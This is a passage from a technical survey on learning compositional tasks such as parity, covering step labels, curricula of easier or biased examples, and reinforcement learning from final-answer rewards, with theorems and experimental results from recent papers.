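Sato and colleagues also developed an automatic search for a good order. They train a small transformer briefly on many orders at once and keep the orders on which the loss falls fastest. Starting from random orders, the search worked for sequences of up to 13 values, which have about six billion possible orders. For integer multiplication, they found that the lowest digit should come first, as expected from the direction of the carries. The search can only rearrange steps that someone has already supplied.

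A model given room for intermediate steps must still learn what to write there. Abbe and colleagues, who introduced the globality degree, extended their hardness theorem for the cycle task to show that transformers still fail when they can write intermediate symbols but receive no labels for them. Labelled steps can remove the obstacle if each one depends on only a few of the input symbols and earlier steps.

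A model trained on labelled steps may still fail on inputs longer than those it saw in training. Abbe and colleagues therefore designed steps that depend only on the question and the previous state, so that the model can apply the same rule repeatedly. After training on parities of up to 30 bits, their models handled parities of 50 to 55 bits.

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, 2023) found that intermediate steps helped language models only when closely related variables appeared together in the training data, in small, overlapping groups. The models could then reason through intermediate variables to connect two that they had never seen together.

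### How many labels are enough

*Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes collecting written solutions for fine-tuning as expensive. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that using an automatic checker to reward a model for each correct claim in its reasoning took a lot of computation and gave inconsistent results. The results may have been inconsistent because the checker mistook tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, for final claims.

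Larger steps need fewer labels but give a weaker signal, as the table shows for the parity of 32 bits out of 64. The number of labels includes the final one. The signal is the largest typical value that the bound for orthogonal targets allows for the first step, in units where $G = 1$.

| Bits combined in the first step | Labels per example | Candidates for the first step | Largest typical signal |
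|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 | 1/45 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 | 1/797 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 1/66,500 |
| 16 | 3 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1/22,000,000 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/1,350,000,000 |

Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of step labels could give a similar advantage as problems grow. For parity, a counting argument suggests that it could not, at least if every label is a product of some of the relevant bits. With $c$ labels per example, at least one step must add $k/c$ or more new bits. For any fixed $c$, the number of new bits in the hardest step therefore grows in proportion to $k$, and that step's signal still shrinks exponentially when $k$ is a fixed fraction of $d$.

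## Training on easier examples instead of step labels

Final labels alone can give a stronger signal if some of the training examples are easier. For a parity, an easy example has mostly +1 bits. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so an input with a single −1 has the label −1 exactly when the parity includes that bit. For a chain of steps, an easy example is a shorter chain.

### Biased bits

In the parity problems so far, each bit was +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose instead that the bits are still independent but each has mean $\mu$, and let $\chi_S$ be the parity of a set $S$ of $k$ bits. If bit $x_i$ belongs to $S$, multiplying $\chi_S$ by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits, whose average is $\mu^{k-1}$. The covariance is this average minus the product of the two separate averages, $\mu^k$ and $\mu$:

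$$\mathrm{Cov}(\chi_S, x_i) = \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} = \mu^{k-1}(1 - \mu^2)$$

If $x_i$ does not belong to $S$, the product has $k+1$ bits and the covariance is zero. With fair bits ($\mu = 0$), the covariance is also zero for the relevant bits if $k \ge 2$. With $k = 10$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the covariance for each relevant bit is about 0.074, so a couple of thousand examples are enough to pick out the ten relevant bits among 100.

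| Bits in the parity, $k$ | $\mu = 0$ | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\mu = 0.9$ | Best choice of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25, at $\mu = 0.71$ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.074 | 0.074, at $\mu = 0.90$ |
| 32 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.007 | 0.023, at $\mu = 0.97$ |

With a fixed bias, the signal still shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The best bias is $\mu = \sqrt{(k-1)/(k+1)}$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. At this bias, the covariance falls only in proportion to $1/k$.

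Bias also makes partly correct guesses correlate with the target. The covariance of two $k$-bit parities that share $m$ bits is $\mu^{2(k-m)} - \mu^{2k}$. For $k = 10$ and $\mu = 0.9$, a guess with nine correct bits has a covariance of 0.69 with the target, a guess with five has 0.23, and a guess with none has 0. With fair bits, all three covariances would be zero.

Writing each bit as $\mu + z_i$, where $z_i$ averages zero, leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying out the parity gives a term for each bit, each pair of bits and so on, up to the product of all the $z_i$. As Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, the parity is now a staircase function, which gradient training can learn one bit at a time.

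### From biased bits back to fair ones

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that fully connected networks could fit biased examples perfectly and still make errors on fair ones. With 100 bits and $\mu = 0.9$, a biased input contains about five −1s, and inputs with around 50, as in a typical fair input, practically never occur. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train the network first on biased examples, where it learns which bits matter, and then on fair examples, where it learns to combine those bits on ordinary inputs.

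They prove that this curriculum works for any even $k$ up to $d$. With a loss that first subtracts the average label and the average output, a two-layer network needs about $d^3k^8$ operations, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient methods of limited precision that train only on fair bits need a number of operations that grows like $d$ raised to a multiple of $k$. The first phase has to use a bias of about $1 - 1/k$, because with a fixed bias the number of operations becomes exponential in $k$. For the more common hinge loss, the bound is much larger, at $d^{19}$. Both proofs assume that the two layers are trained separately, from specially chosen initial weights.

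The experiments used ordinary SGD on the squared loss to train a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on the parity of 20 bits out of 100. With $\mu = 0.95$ in the first phase, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on fair inputs stayed at 50 per cent throughout that phase, then dropped quickly once the second phase began. Without a curriculum, the network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

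Cornacchia and Mossel also varied the bias for a parity of 10 bits. Training took more than 100,000 steps both when the bits were nearly fair and when only one bit in a thousand differed from the rest. The covariance formula explains both results, since $\mu^{k-1}$ is tiny in the first case and $1-\mu^2$ is tiny in the second.

Medvedev and colleagues argue that the order of the examples is not essential. They draw half of the training examples from fair bits and half from inputs that contain only one −1 on average. An efficient algorithm can then learn any parity on $d$ bits from about $d^2$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, even if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The easier examples therefore make efficient learning possible despite label noise, which causes Gaussian elimination to fail on fair bits. In experiments, standard gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network also learned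 noisy parities from such a mixture, including parities of many bits.

The same mixture works for every parity, so it can be chosen without knowing which bits matter. Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the choice of inputs may depend on the target, the inputs can encode a complete description of it, which a specially built network can decode without using the labels. They call this a form of cheating. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of functions are learnable from other training inputs but not from inputs distributed like the test inputs, so matching the two is not always best.

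The order of training examples can matter when easy ones are rare. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, use a fixed dataset in which a small fraction $\rho$ of the inputs have few −1s. They find these inputs by counting the −1s and train the network on them first. If the data are shuffled instead, the examples with fair random bits contribute nothing on average to the correlation between the label and a single bit, so the correlation is $\rho$ times what it is on the easy examples alone. If 1 per cent of the examples are easy, the correlation is a hundredth as large, and detecting it takes at least about ten thousand times as many examples.

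They prove a gap in training steps for parities over a fixed number of bits, at least six. If the fraction $\rho$ of easy examples is below about $d^{-4}$, training that starts with the easy examples takes about $d$ steps, whereas training on shuffled examples takes at least about $d^2$. The lower bound assumes large batches and added noise in the gradients. The curriculum also needs a dataset whose size grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. At $d = 100$, a fraction of $d^{-4}$ means one easy example in 100 million.

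Their experiments cover more practical fractions of easy examples. The target was the parity of 5 bits out of 100, and the easy inputs contained one −1 on average. The number of training steps did not depend on $\rho$ with the curriculum, but without it the number rose as easy examples became rarer. But when half of the examples were easy, training on them first was slower than training on everything at once. This is consistent with Medvedev and colleagues' success with a half-and-half mixture.

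Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) extend the idea beyond parities in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*. They prove that if the inputs are given a random bias, SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can learn any function of a few unknown bits from about $d^2$ examples. They prove a similar result for Gaussian inputs and one unknown direction. Without the bias, SGD needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples in that setting when the information exponent $k$ is 3 or more.

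Shifting the average input in a random direction removes this dependence on $k$. For example, the function $z^3 - 3z$ has information exponent 3, so it has zero correlation with $z$ when $z$ is a standard Gaussian. Changing the input to $z + m$ makes that correlation $3m^2$. When the function is known and only the direction is missing, about $d \log^2 d$ examples are enough to succeed with probability just under one half, because half of random starts point away from the target. As in the parity curriculum, the learner returns to ordinary inputs once it has learned a rough direction from the shifted ones.

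### Short compositions before long ones

In the $k$-fold composition task, which alternates hidden lookup tables with given ones, a shorter chain is an easier example. In the earlier example with $N = 3$, a chain with one hidden and one given table starts from 1, passes through $\pi_1$ and $\sigma_1$, and ends at 1. The learner can see that $\sigma_1$ sends only 2 to 1, so it can infer from the final label alone that the hidden table $\pi_1$ sends 1 to 2.

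With both pairs of tables, the chain from 1 ends at 3. Working backwards through $\sigma_2$ shows that $\pi_2$ must have produced a 2, but not which number went into $\pi_2$. A learner that already knows $\pi_1$ can work out that that number was 1.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a curriculum for a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers. They use a cyclic version of the task, in which a chain can start at any of the $k$ positions. The first stage uses chains with one pair of tables, and each later stage doubles the length. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the weights that turn the model's internal values into answers.

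In the first stage, the first layer learns all the hidden tables. To answer correctly from entry $j$ of position $i$, it must look up entry $\pi_i(j)$ of the given table at the same position. That entry always matches the label, while entries of the other given tables match it only by chance, so their contributions cancel in the average gradient. In the second stage, the second layer learns to continue from the end of one pair to the start of the next. Each later layer also only has to learn one connection, because the layer below already computes both halves.

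The proof requires about $k^4N^6$ examples per stage, up to logarithmic factors. That is about a billion for $k = 16$ and $N = 5$, but the number grows only polynomially, while a statistical query learner restricted to full-length chains needs resources exponential in $k$. The proof also relies on a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and in which some of the weights already copy information to the right places.

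Training on a mixture of all lengths gives the same guarantee. Although every layer is available from the start, the layers still learn in order. An untrained attention layer averages all positions equally, so its output carries no information about the chain, and the layer above it receives no useful gradient until the lower one has learned. In the first step, the first layer learns from the shortest chains, which allows the second layer to learn in the next step, and so on.

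Wang and colleagues tested both methods with $N = 5$ on networks that matched the theorems. With staged training, a five-layer network learned 16-fold composition, and its loss on each length reached zero after the stage for that length. With mixed training, a four-layer network learned 8-fold composition. The standard transformer that had failed when trained only on 4-fold chains learned the task from 100,000 examples divided equally among 1-, 2- and 4-fold chains.

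This last experiment is the best evidence that the effect does not depend on the special architecture. But it covers only one short length, so it does not show how the number of examples needed grows with length for a standard transformer.

### Choosing which shorter problems to label

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, published in June 2026, lets the learner choose shorter problems. The learner has to predict the state of a semiautomaton after $T$ steps without being given the update rule. A semiautomaton is a system whose next state depends on its current state and the next input symbol, such as a running total that starts again at zero when it reaches 7. The learner can query the final state of a problem of any length, and each answer counts as one label.

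Joining short solutions is not enough, because their errors add up. If a long problem has 16 blocks and the final answer may be wrong a quarter of the time, each block's error rate has to be about 1/64. Learning single steps accurately enough to join $T$ of them directly would take a number of examples proportional to $T$.

The paper's algorithm, AutoLearn, reduces the errors by boosting. It trains several models in turn, each with more emphasis on the examples that earlier models got wrong, and combines their outputs by vote. It does this at several lengths. For example, a problem of 65,536 steps divides into 16 blocks of 4,096 steps, then into blocks of 256, 16 and 1. AutoLearn trains models only on single steps, then combines them by voting and joining to solve longer and longer blocks.

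For a fixed target accuracy, the number of labels grows as $2^{\sqrt{\log T}}$, apart from further logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is slower than any fixed power of $T$. A learner that labels every state in each chosen problem can need a number of labels proportional to $T$, and so can an end-to-end learner.

A second version replaces the labels with a checker that accepts or rejects a proposed final state for a block. The algorithm starts with a model that already solves short blocks with reasonable probability. If that model solves each of 20 blocks half the time, it solves the whole problem only about once in a million attempts. The algorithm instead guesses the end of the first block until the checker accepts a guess, then starts the next block from there. The number of guesses needed therefore depends on the model's success rate on a single block rather than on the whole problem.

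These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The same deterministic rule must apply at every step, and the current state must contain everything that matters about the past. A state may be a whole block of text, but these requirements still exclude transformers that can look back over their entire input. The learner must also be able to obtain or check answers at any length and from any intermediate state. The theorems assume a procedure that can fit a one-step rule to data, and they do not cover whether gradient descent would find that rule.

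The paper counts a label for the state after 1,000 steps the same as a label for the state after one. This is reasonable if a computer can find a distant state quickly, as it can for sums. But if a person has to work through every step, asking for one distant state saves little effort.

### What the designer has to supply

Training on easier examples requires only final answers, not the result of every step, but someone has to know what makes an example easier and be able to label it. For a hidden parity, a machine that returns the label of any chosen input would be enough, even if nobody knew how it worked. A direct algorithm could use it to find the parity in $d$ queries by setting one bit at a time to −1. Biased training achieves something similar with random inputs and ordinary gradient descent.

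The difference between easier examples and step labels is smaller for composition, because the final label of a one-pair chain is an intermediate result of a longer chain that contains it. Wang and colleagues point out that their mixed training is equivalent, on average, to predicting the answers for several lengths on the same input. Short examples therefore provide much the same information as step labels, but they don't have to come from the same inputs as the long ones.

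Some curricula simplify an example by revealing part of its solution. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) compares two curricula for fine-tuning on parity, one that gradually increases depth and one that gradually removes hints. Both reached more than 99.9 per cent accuracy with about 200 examples, while training without a curriculum needed about a million.

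*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds partial products to the input as hints and gradually replaces them with zeros. A two-layer network trained this way on a parity of 12 out of 25 bits, with a tenth of the labels wrong, learned to answer without hints, whereas direct training failed. A random mixture of all the stages also worked, so the gradual order was again unnecessary. But the designer has to know which bits are relevant to write the hints, which makes this method closer to intermediate supervision.

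Easier inputs may also leave too much for the network to work out. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) lengthens a parity one bit at a time by setting all later bits to +1. After each phase, the network's internal result becomes an additional input to the next phase. If that result represents the product so far, the network only has to combine it with one new bit. This method did substantially better than training on the same sequence of examples without the stored results. It needed no labels for those results, but it required changing the model as well as the data.

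### When easier examples do not help

Easier examples help only if they depend on the same rule as the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel construct a function, called a Hamming mixture, that equals one parity when an input has few +1s and a different parity when it has more. A network trained first on inputs with few +1s learns which bits the first parity uses, but this doesn't help it learn the second. They prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent fails to learn on fully connected networks of polynomial size. They conjecture that gradually changing how often +1s appear would work, because the network would then train on inputs of every relevant kind.

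Even when the rule stays the same, the curriculum may help a network learn only part of it. Abbe and colleagues tried their curriculum on sums of two parities. It helped with $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$, whose second term adds only one bit to the first. When the second term was a parity of six other bits, the curriculum sped up learning only for the first term. It hardly helped with $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6)$. The researchers suggest that the method mainly helps a network learn the term with the fewest bits.

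A fixed dataset may contain no easy examples to select. Among random strings of 100 fair bits, fewer than one in $10^{16}$ has ten or fewer −1s. Cornacchia and Mossel say an important limitation of their method is that it needs labelled examples from a chosen distribution.

In the picture task, easy examples may require sub-labels. If most lines sloped upwards, the final label would have the same covariance with each sub-label as in the biased-bit calculation. Someone could collect such pictures without labelling them individually if upward slopes were more common in the source, but would have to sort pictures from a balanced collection by slope first. Using shorter examples doesn't avoid this work, because the final label for a group of one picture is its sub-label.

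## Reinforcement learning from the final answer alone

Step labels and easier examples both require extra training material, while reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check final answers. The model writes its own intermediate steps and an answer, and a checker returns an outcome reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes this as the standard tool for improving language models' reasoning in mathematics and programming. However, a 50-step solution gets only one reward, which training has to use to adjust all 50 steps.

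### How a reward changes the steps

Write $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_S)$ for an attempt of $S$ steps, $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\mathbf{w}$ writes it, and $r(y)$ for its reward. The average reward is the model's probability of success, $\sum_y \pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y)\,r(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi_{\mathbf{w}} = \pi_{\mathbf{w}} \nabla \log \pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, its gradient is

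$$\nabla \Pr[\text{success}] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r(y) \sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla \log \pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y_s \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{s-1})\right]$$

where the average runs over the model's own attempts. This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from a batch of attempts and moves the weights in its direction. Each successful attempt makes all of its own steps more likely, including any mistakes that happened not to spoil the answer. Failed attempts have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing.

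GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a popular variant that compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

so failed attempts make their steps less likely when other attempts succeed. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, GRPO typically applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt. If all attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes no gradient.

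### Too few successes

If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and a solution needs 50 correct steps, the model succeeds in $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, of its attempts. If it makes eight attempts at a problem, all eight fail 96 per cent of the time. In general, a group of $K$ attempts with success rate $p$ fails completely with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 18.5 per cent of groups of 16 fail completely when the success rate is 10 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent when it is 30 per cent.

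*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs on 64,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem at each step. On many hard problems, the models produced no correct attempts for long stretches of training, and the weaker model had more such problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's performance across checkpoints. But a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show how much the missing gradients reduced performance.

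Adding problems of the same difficulty or training for longer does not help, as *POPE* (2026) points out, because the update on a problem with no successes is exactly zero. More attempts per problem do help, but at a success rate of 0.5 per cent each success takes 194 attempts on average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to problems that a model rarely solves. In tests on mazes and school mathematics, its method kept more problems solvable than GRPO did, but it also gets no gradient from a problem without a correct attempt.

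*Max Out GRPO Signal* instead starts the model's attempts from a partial solution, which it later removes. In the 50-step example, supplying the first 40 steps would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 35 per cent. The paper compares the methods at equal training compute. Its method completed about 2.1 passes over the data in the time GRPO needed for one, because the model had less to write, and kept improving after GRPO had levelled off.

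Rare successes can still be very informative. If any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, every correct attempt contains only correct steps. The average gradient is then small but points in a useful direction, as it did in the chain of multiplied weights.

### Frequent successes that carry no information

A model can also learn nothing even when it often succeeds. Daniel Barzilai, Yotam Wolf and Ronen Basri analyse when this happens in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, published in February 2026. Their model can already perform every operation a solution needs, but it has to learn which one to use at each step. It chooses each operation with probabilities that depend only on the step's position. It retries every problem until its answer passes the check, and training uses only the successful attempts.

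For a given operation at a given step, let $p$ be the probability that the model chooses it, and let $q$ be the share of successful attempts that use it at that step. Each successful attempt raises the score of the chosen operation and lowers the score of every operation in proportion to its current probability. The average change in the operation's score is therefore proportional to $q - p$, so an operation becomes more likely if it is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts.

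The paper calls the operations tasks and defines the task-advantage ratio as

$$R = \frac{\Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{operation chosen}]}{\Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{operation not chosen}]}$$

By Bayes' rule, $q = p \cdot \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{operation chosen}]/\Pr[\text{success}]$. Writing the overall success rate as a weighted average of the two conditional rates then gives the exact relation

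$$q - p = q\,(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Training reinforces the operation if $R$ is above 1 and suppresses it if $R$ is below 1. For example, suppose a model uses an operation in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 60 per cent of the attempts that use it and 40 per cent of those that don't. Then $R = 1.5$, and the operation appears in 60 per cent of successful attempts, compared with 50 per cent of all attempts. If $R = 1$, the average update is zero however often the model succeeds.

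Parity is very close to this last case. In Barzilai, Wolf and Basri's setup, the model goes through $d$ random bits one by one and either multiplies each into a running product or skips it. An attempt succeeds if the final product equals the parity of an unknown set of bits. At the start of training, the model makes each choice at random.

Suppose the model has made the correct choice for one particular bit. With probability $2^{-(d-1)}$, all its other choices are correct too, and the answer is certain to be right. Otherwise the model has computed a different parity, which agrees with the target on half of all inputs. The probability of success is therefore

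$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{-(d-1)}\right) + 2^{-(d-1)} = \frac{1}{2} + 2^{-d}$$

If the choice for that bit is wrong, the model succeeds exactly half the time, whatever it does with the other bits. The ratio is $R = 1 + 2^{-(d-1)}$. With 30 bits, the share of correct choices is about five in ten billion higher among successful attempts than among all attempts. Detecting a difference that small takes around $10^{18}$ successful attempts, even though about half of all attempts succeed.

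### When partial progress pays

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri contrast parity with tasks in which each wrong step lowers the chance of success. In their example, a wrong choice at step $s$ multiplies this chance by a factor $\lambda_s$ below 1, which represents how often the model recovers from the mistake. The correct choice therefore makes success $1/\lambda_s$ times as likely as a wrong one, regardless of how many other steps there are or how many of them are wrong.

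The table compares three 50-step tasks. The last column shows how often the correct choice for a given step appears among successful attempts.

| Effect of a wrong step | Correct choices at the start | Success rate | Attempts per success | Correct choices among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is always wrong | 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 100% |
| The chance of success falls by a fifth | 50% | 0.5% | 194 | 55.6% |
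| The answer is right half the time (parity) | 50% | 50% | 2 | 50%, plus less than 10⁻¹³% |

The paper proves that training finds the correct sequence if every correct choice keeps a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1. For a fixed target accuracy and fixed starting probabilities, the number of updates grows as $(1 + 1/\alpha)\,S^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. For tasks like the one in the second row, $\alpha$ does not depend on $S$. In the paper's simulations, the number of updates also grows roughly quadratically for such tasks, while for parity it grows exponentially.

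However, the theorem counts updates, not the attempts needed to get successful answers. In the second row, the model chooses correctly half the time, so each step multiplies the average chance of success by 0.9. With 200 steps, the initial success rate is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and the first success would take around 1.4 billion attempts. The number of updates grows only quadratically with the number of steps, but the number of attempts needed at the start grows exponentially. The proof also uses batches whose size grows as $S^2$, so even the number of successful attempts it requires grows roughly as $S^4$.

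The paper argues that language models rarely face problems like parity, because wrong steps usually make a correct answer less likely. That is plausible for ordinary mathematics, but partial progress increases the reward only if the model often gets enough of the other steps right. A two-step example in the paper shows how training can otherwise go in the wrong direction. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each also 1 or 2. The checker always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1 and rejects everything else.

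The best strategy is always to write 1. If the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, then writing 1 at one step leads to success with probability $p$, since the other digit must also be 1. Writing 2 leads to success with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore

$$R = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which is above 1 only when $p$ is above 1/3. If the model starts with $p = 0.4$, training on very large batches leads to a success rate of 100 per cent. If it starts with $p = 0.3$, the success rate rises from 33.5 to 50 per cent while the model learns always to write 2. Changing only one of the two digits would then make every answer wrong. This is a true local optimum, and neither more attempts nor more precise gradients would get the model out of it.

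### A critical length

Successes can be rare and uninformative. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that starts in one of $d$ states and has to apply $L$ transitions from its prompt, one after another. The model can already apply any single transition, but it has to learn which transition in the prompt belongs to each step. At first, it attends equally to all of them.

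Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the model moves to the correct next state, minus the probability that it moves to a particular unrelated state. Under some technical conditions, Huang and colleagues show that the success rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L$$

and that the gradient for the attention weights is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. The term $1/d$ comes from mistaken attempts that end in the correct state by luck, and it provides no useful gradient. The rest of the success rate shrinks exponentially as the length $L$ grows, just as $\rho^k$ did with the number of pictures. With 96 states, 15 steps and $\Delta = 0.5$, luck accounts for about 345 times as much of the success rate as the model's ability to follow the steps.

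Huang and colleagues prove that training succeeds in polynomial time on problems up to a critical length, a constant set by the pretrained part of the network. For problems more than twice that long, the success rate initially stays close to $1/d$ and the gradient is exponentially small in $L$. The same network can learn longer problems if it receives the correct intermediate states.

In an experiment with 96 states, a model trained only on 5-step problems learned to solve them almost perfectly, but models trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems made almost no progress. When the researchers mixed 5-step, 15-step and 45-step problems in every batch, the model made progress on each length in turn. When the mixture contained only 5-step and 35-step problems, the success rate on the 35-step problems stayed near zero.

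The spacing matters because problems of all lengths train the same attention weights. As the model improves on short problems, $\Delta$ also rises on longer ones. If the next length is only a few times greater, its gradient becomes noticeable before the gradient from the shorter problems fades. If the gap is large, the model has to become almost perfect on short problems before it makes visible progress on long ones. Huang and colleagues call this progression from short to long problems an implicit curriculum, since nobody schedules the order.

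They also used GRPO to train language models to multiply numbers of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, exceeded 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned when it trained on only one length, whether four, five or six digits. When training mixed several lengths, models learned closely spaced lengths one after another, but accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero if the gaps between lengths were wide.

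These results fit the theory, but failure on five-digit numbers has a simpler explanation. A guess at a product of nine or ten digits is almost never right, so GRPO probably had no correct attempts to learn from. The experiment therefore does not show whether the average gradient was also uninformative.

### Simple examples in graph traversal

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where successes are frequent but uninformative. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, and names a starting point. The model writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and succeeds if that is the end of the chain it started on. The efficient solution is to follow the links forward, but an untrained model sometimes moves backwards or jumps to other points.

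Suppose that at 10 per cent of steps the model makes a jump that changes its distance from the end by two or more, and that it otherwise moves forward. After any such jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. From two steps away, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and the reward depends strongly on whether it follows the links. From 50 steps away, it almost always jumps at least once and succeeds 50.3 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

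Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that this difference determines what the model learns. If a fixed share of the training problems starts within a fixed distance of the end, a one-layer linear transformer learns to follow the links in time at most proportional to $n^2$. It then also solves problems that start farther from the end than any in its training data. If every training problem instead starts at a distance from the end that grows in proportion to $n$, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in $n$.

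The proofs assume exact gradients, fixed values in part of the network, and a model that is already more likely to step forward than backward. The positive result also requires a gap between the easy and hard starting distances. In the experiments, training succeeded without this gap, and the researchers suspect that it is necessary only for their proof technique.

The idea was tested on language models that had to solve systems of arithmetic equations. An equation could depend on several others, and more complex equations required more reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems after training with rewards for the final answer and the required format.

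| Model | Training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hardest complexity 15 | Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| | Complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| | Complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Model pretrained on simpler versions, hardest complexity 20 | Complexity 20 only | 43.2% |
| | Complexity 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| | Complexity 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Training on a mixture that left out the hardest problems worked much better than training on those problems alone. Simple problems also helped in a separate test that held the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget fixed. Training on very simple problems alone did not work. The models trained only on the hardest problems levelled off but still solved around half of them. The experiment therefore shows a large disadvantage rather than the near-total lack of learning in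 the theorem.

### Rewarding the steps

Rewards for individual steps could make up for an uninformative final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for judging steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained two kinds of reward models, which are networks that score solutions. An outcome reward model learns only whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model learns whether each step is correct, in this case from 800,000 step labels provided by humans.

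The researchers generated many solutions to each problem with a version of GPT-4 and used each reward model to choose the best one. The process reward model's choices were correct on 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

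The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical ones, using a large process reward model in place of the human labellers. Step labels again produced the better reward model. Part of the gap came from solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct. The researchers never used the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show how much step rewards improve reinforcement learning.

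Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that step rewards may not be necessary. They assume that the outcome is the sum of unknown rewards for individual steps. A learner that sees only these totals can estimate the step rewards by least squares and then use any method designed for step rewards. For a solution of $H$ steps and $n$ recorded attempts, this adds an error of at most about

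$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which a new strategy can visit a situation and take a particular action there more often than the recorded attempts did. Outcome rewards thus need at most polynomially more data than step rewards.

The proof shows why errors in the estimated step rewards cannot go unnoticed by cancelling in the total, with one step scored too high and another too low. If many attempts pass through the same intermediate situation, their beginnings and endings occur in many combinations. The errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if they hardly vary from one beginning or ending to another.

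This argument is much weaker for language models. The situation at each step includes all the text so far, so two attempts that differ at one step never reach the same situation afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole attempts. If the recorded attempts choose at random between two options at each of 50 steps, this ratio can reach $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. It would be only 2 if the situation did not depend on earlier choices. The result also concerns the amount of data, not the computation needed to use it. The same gap makes parity hard to learn even from enough labels.

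*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) qualifies the result further. For a learner that collects its own attempts, it gives an algorithm that needs a reasonable amount of outcome data under a related condition. But it also proves that in some problems, outcome rewards can require exponentially more data than step rewards.

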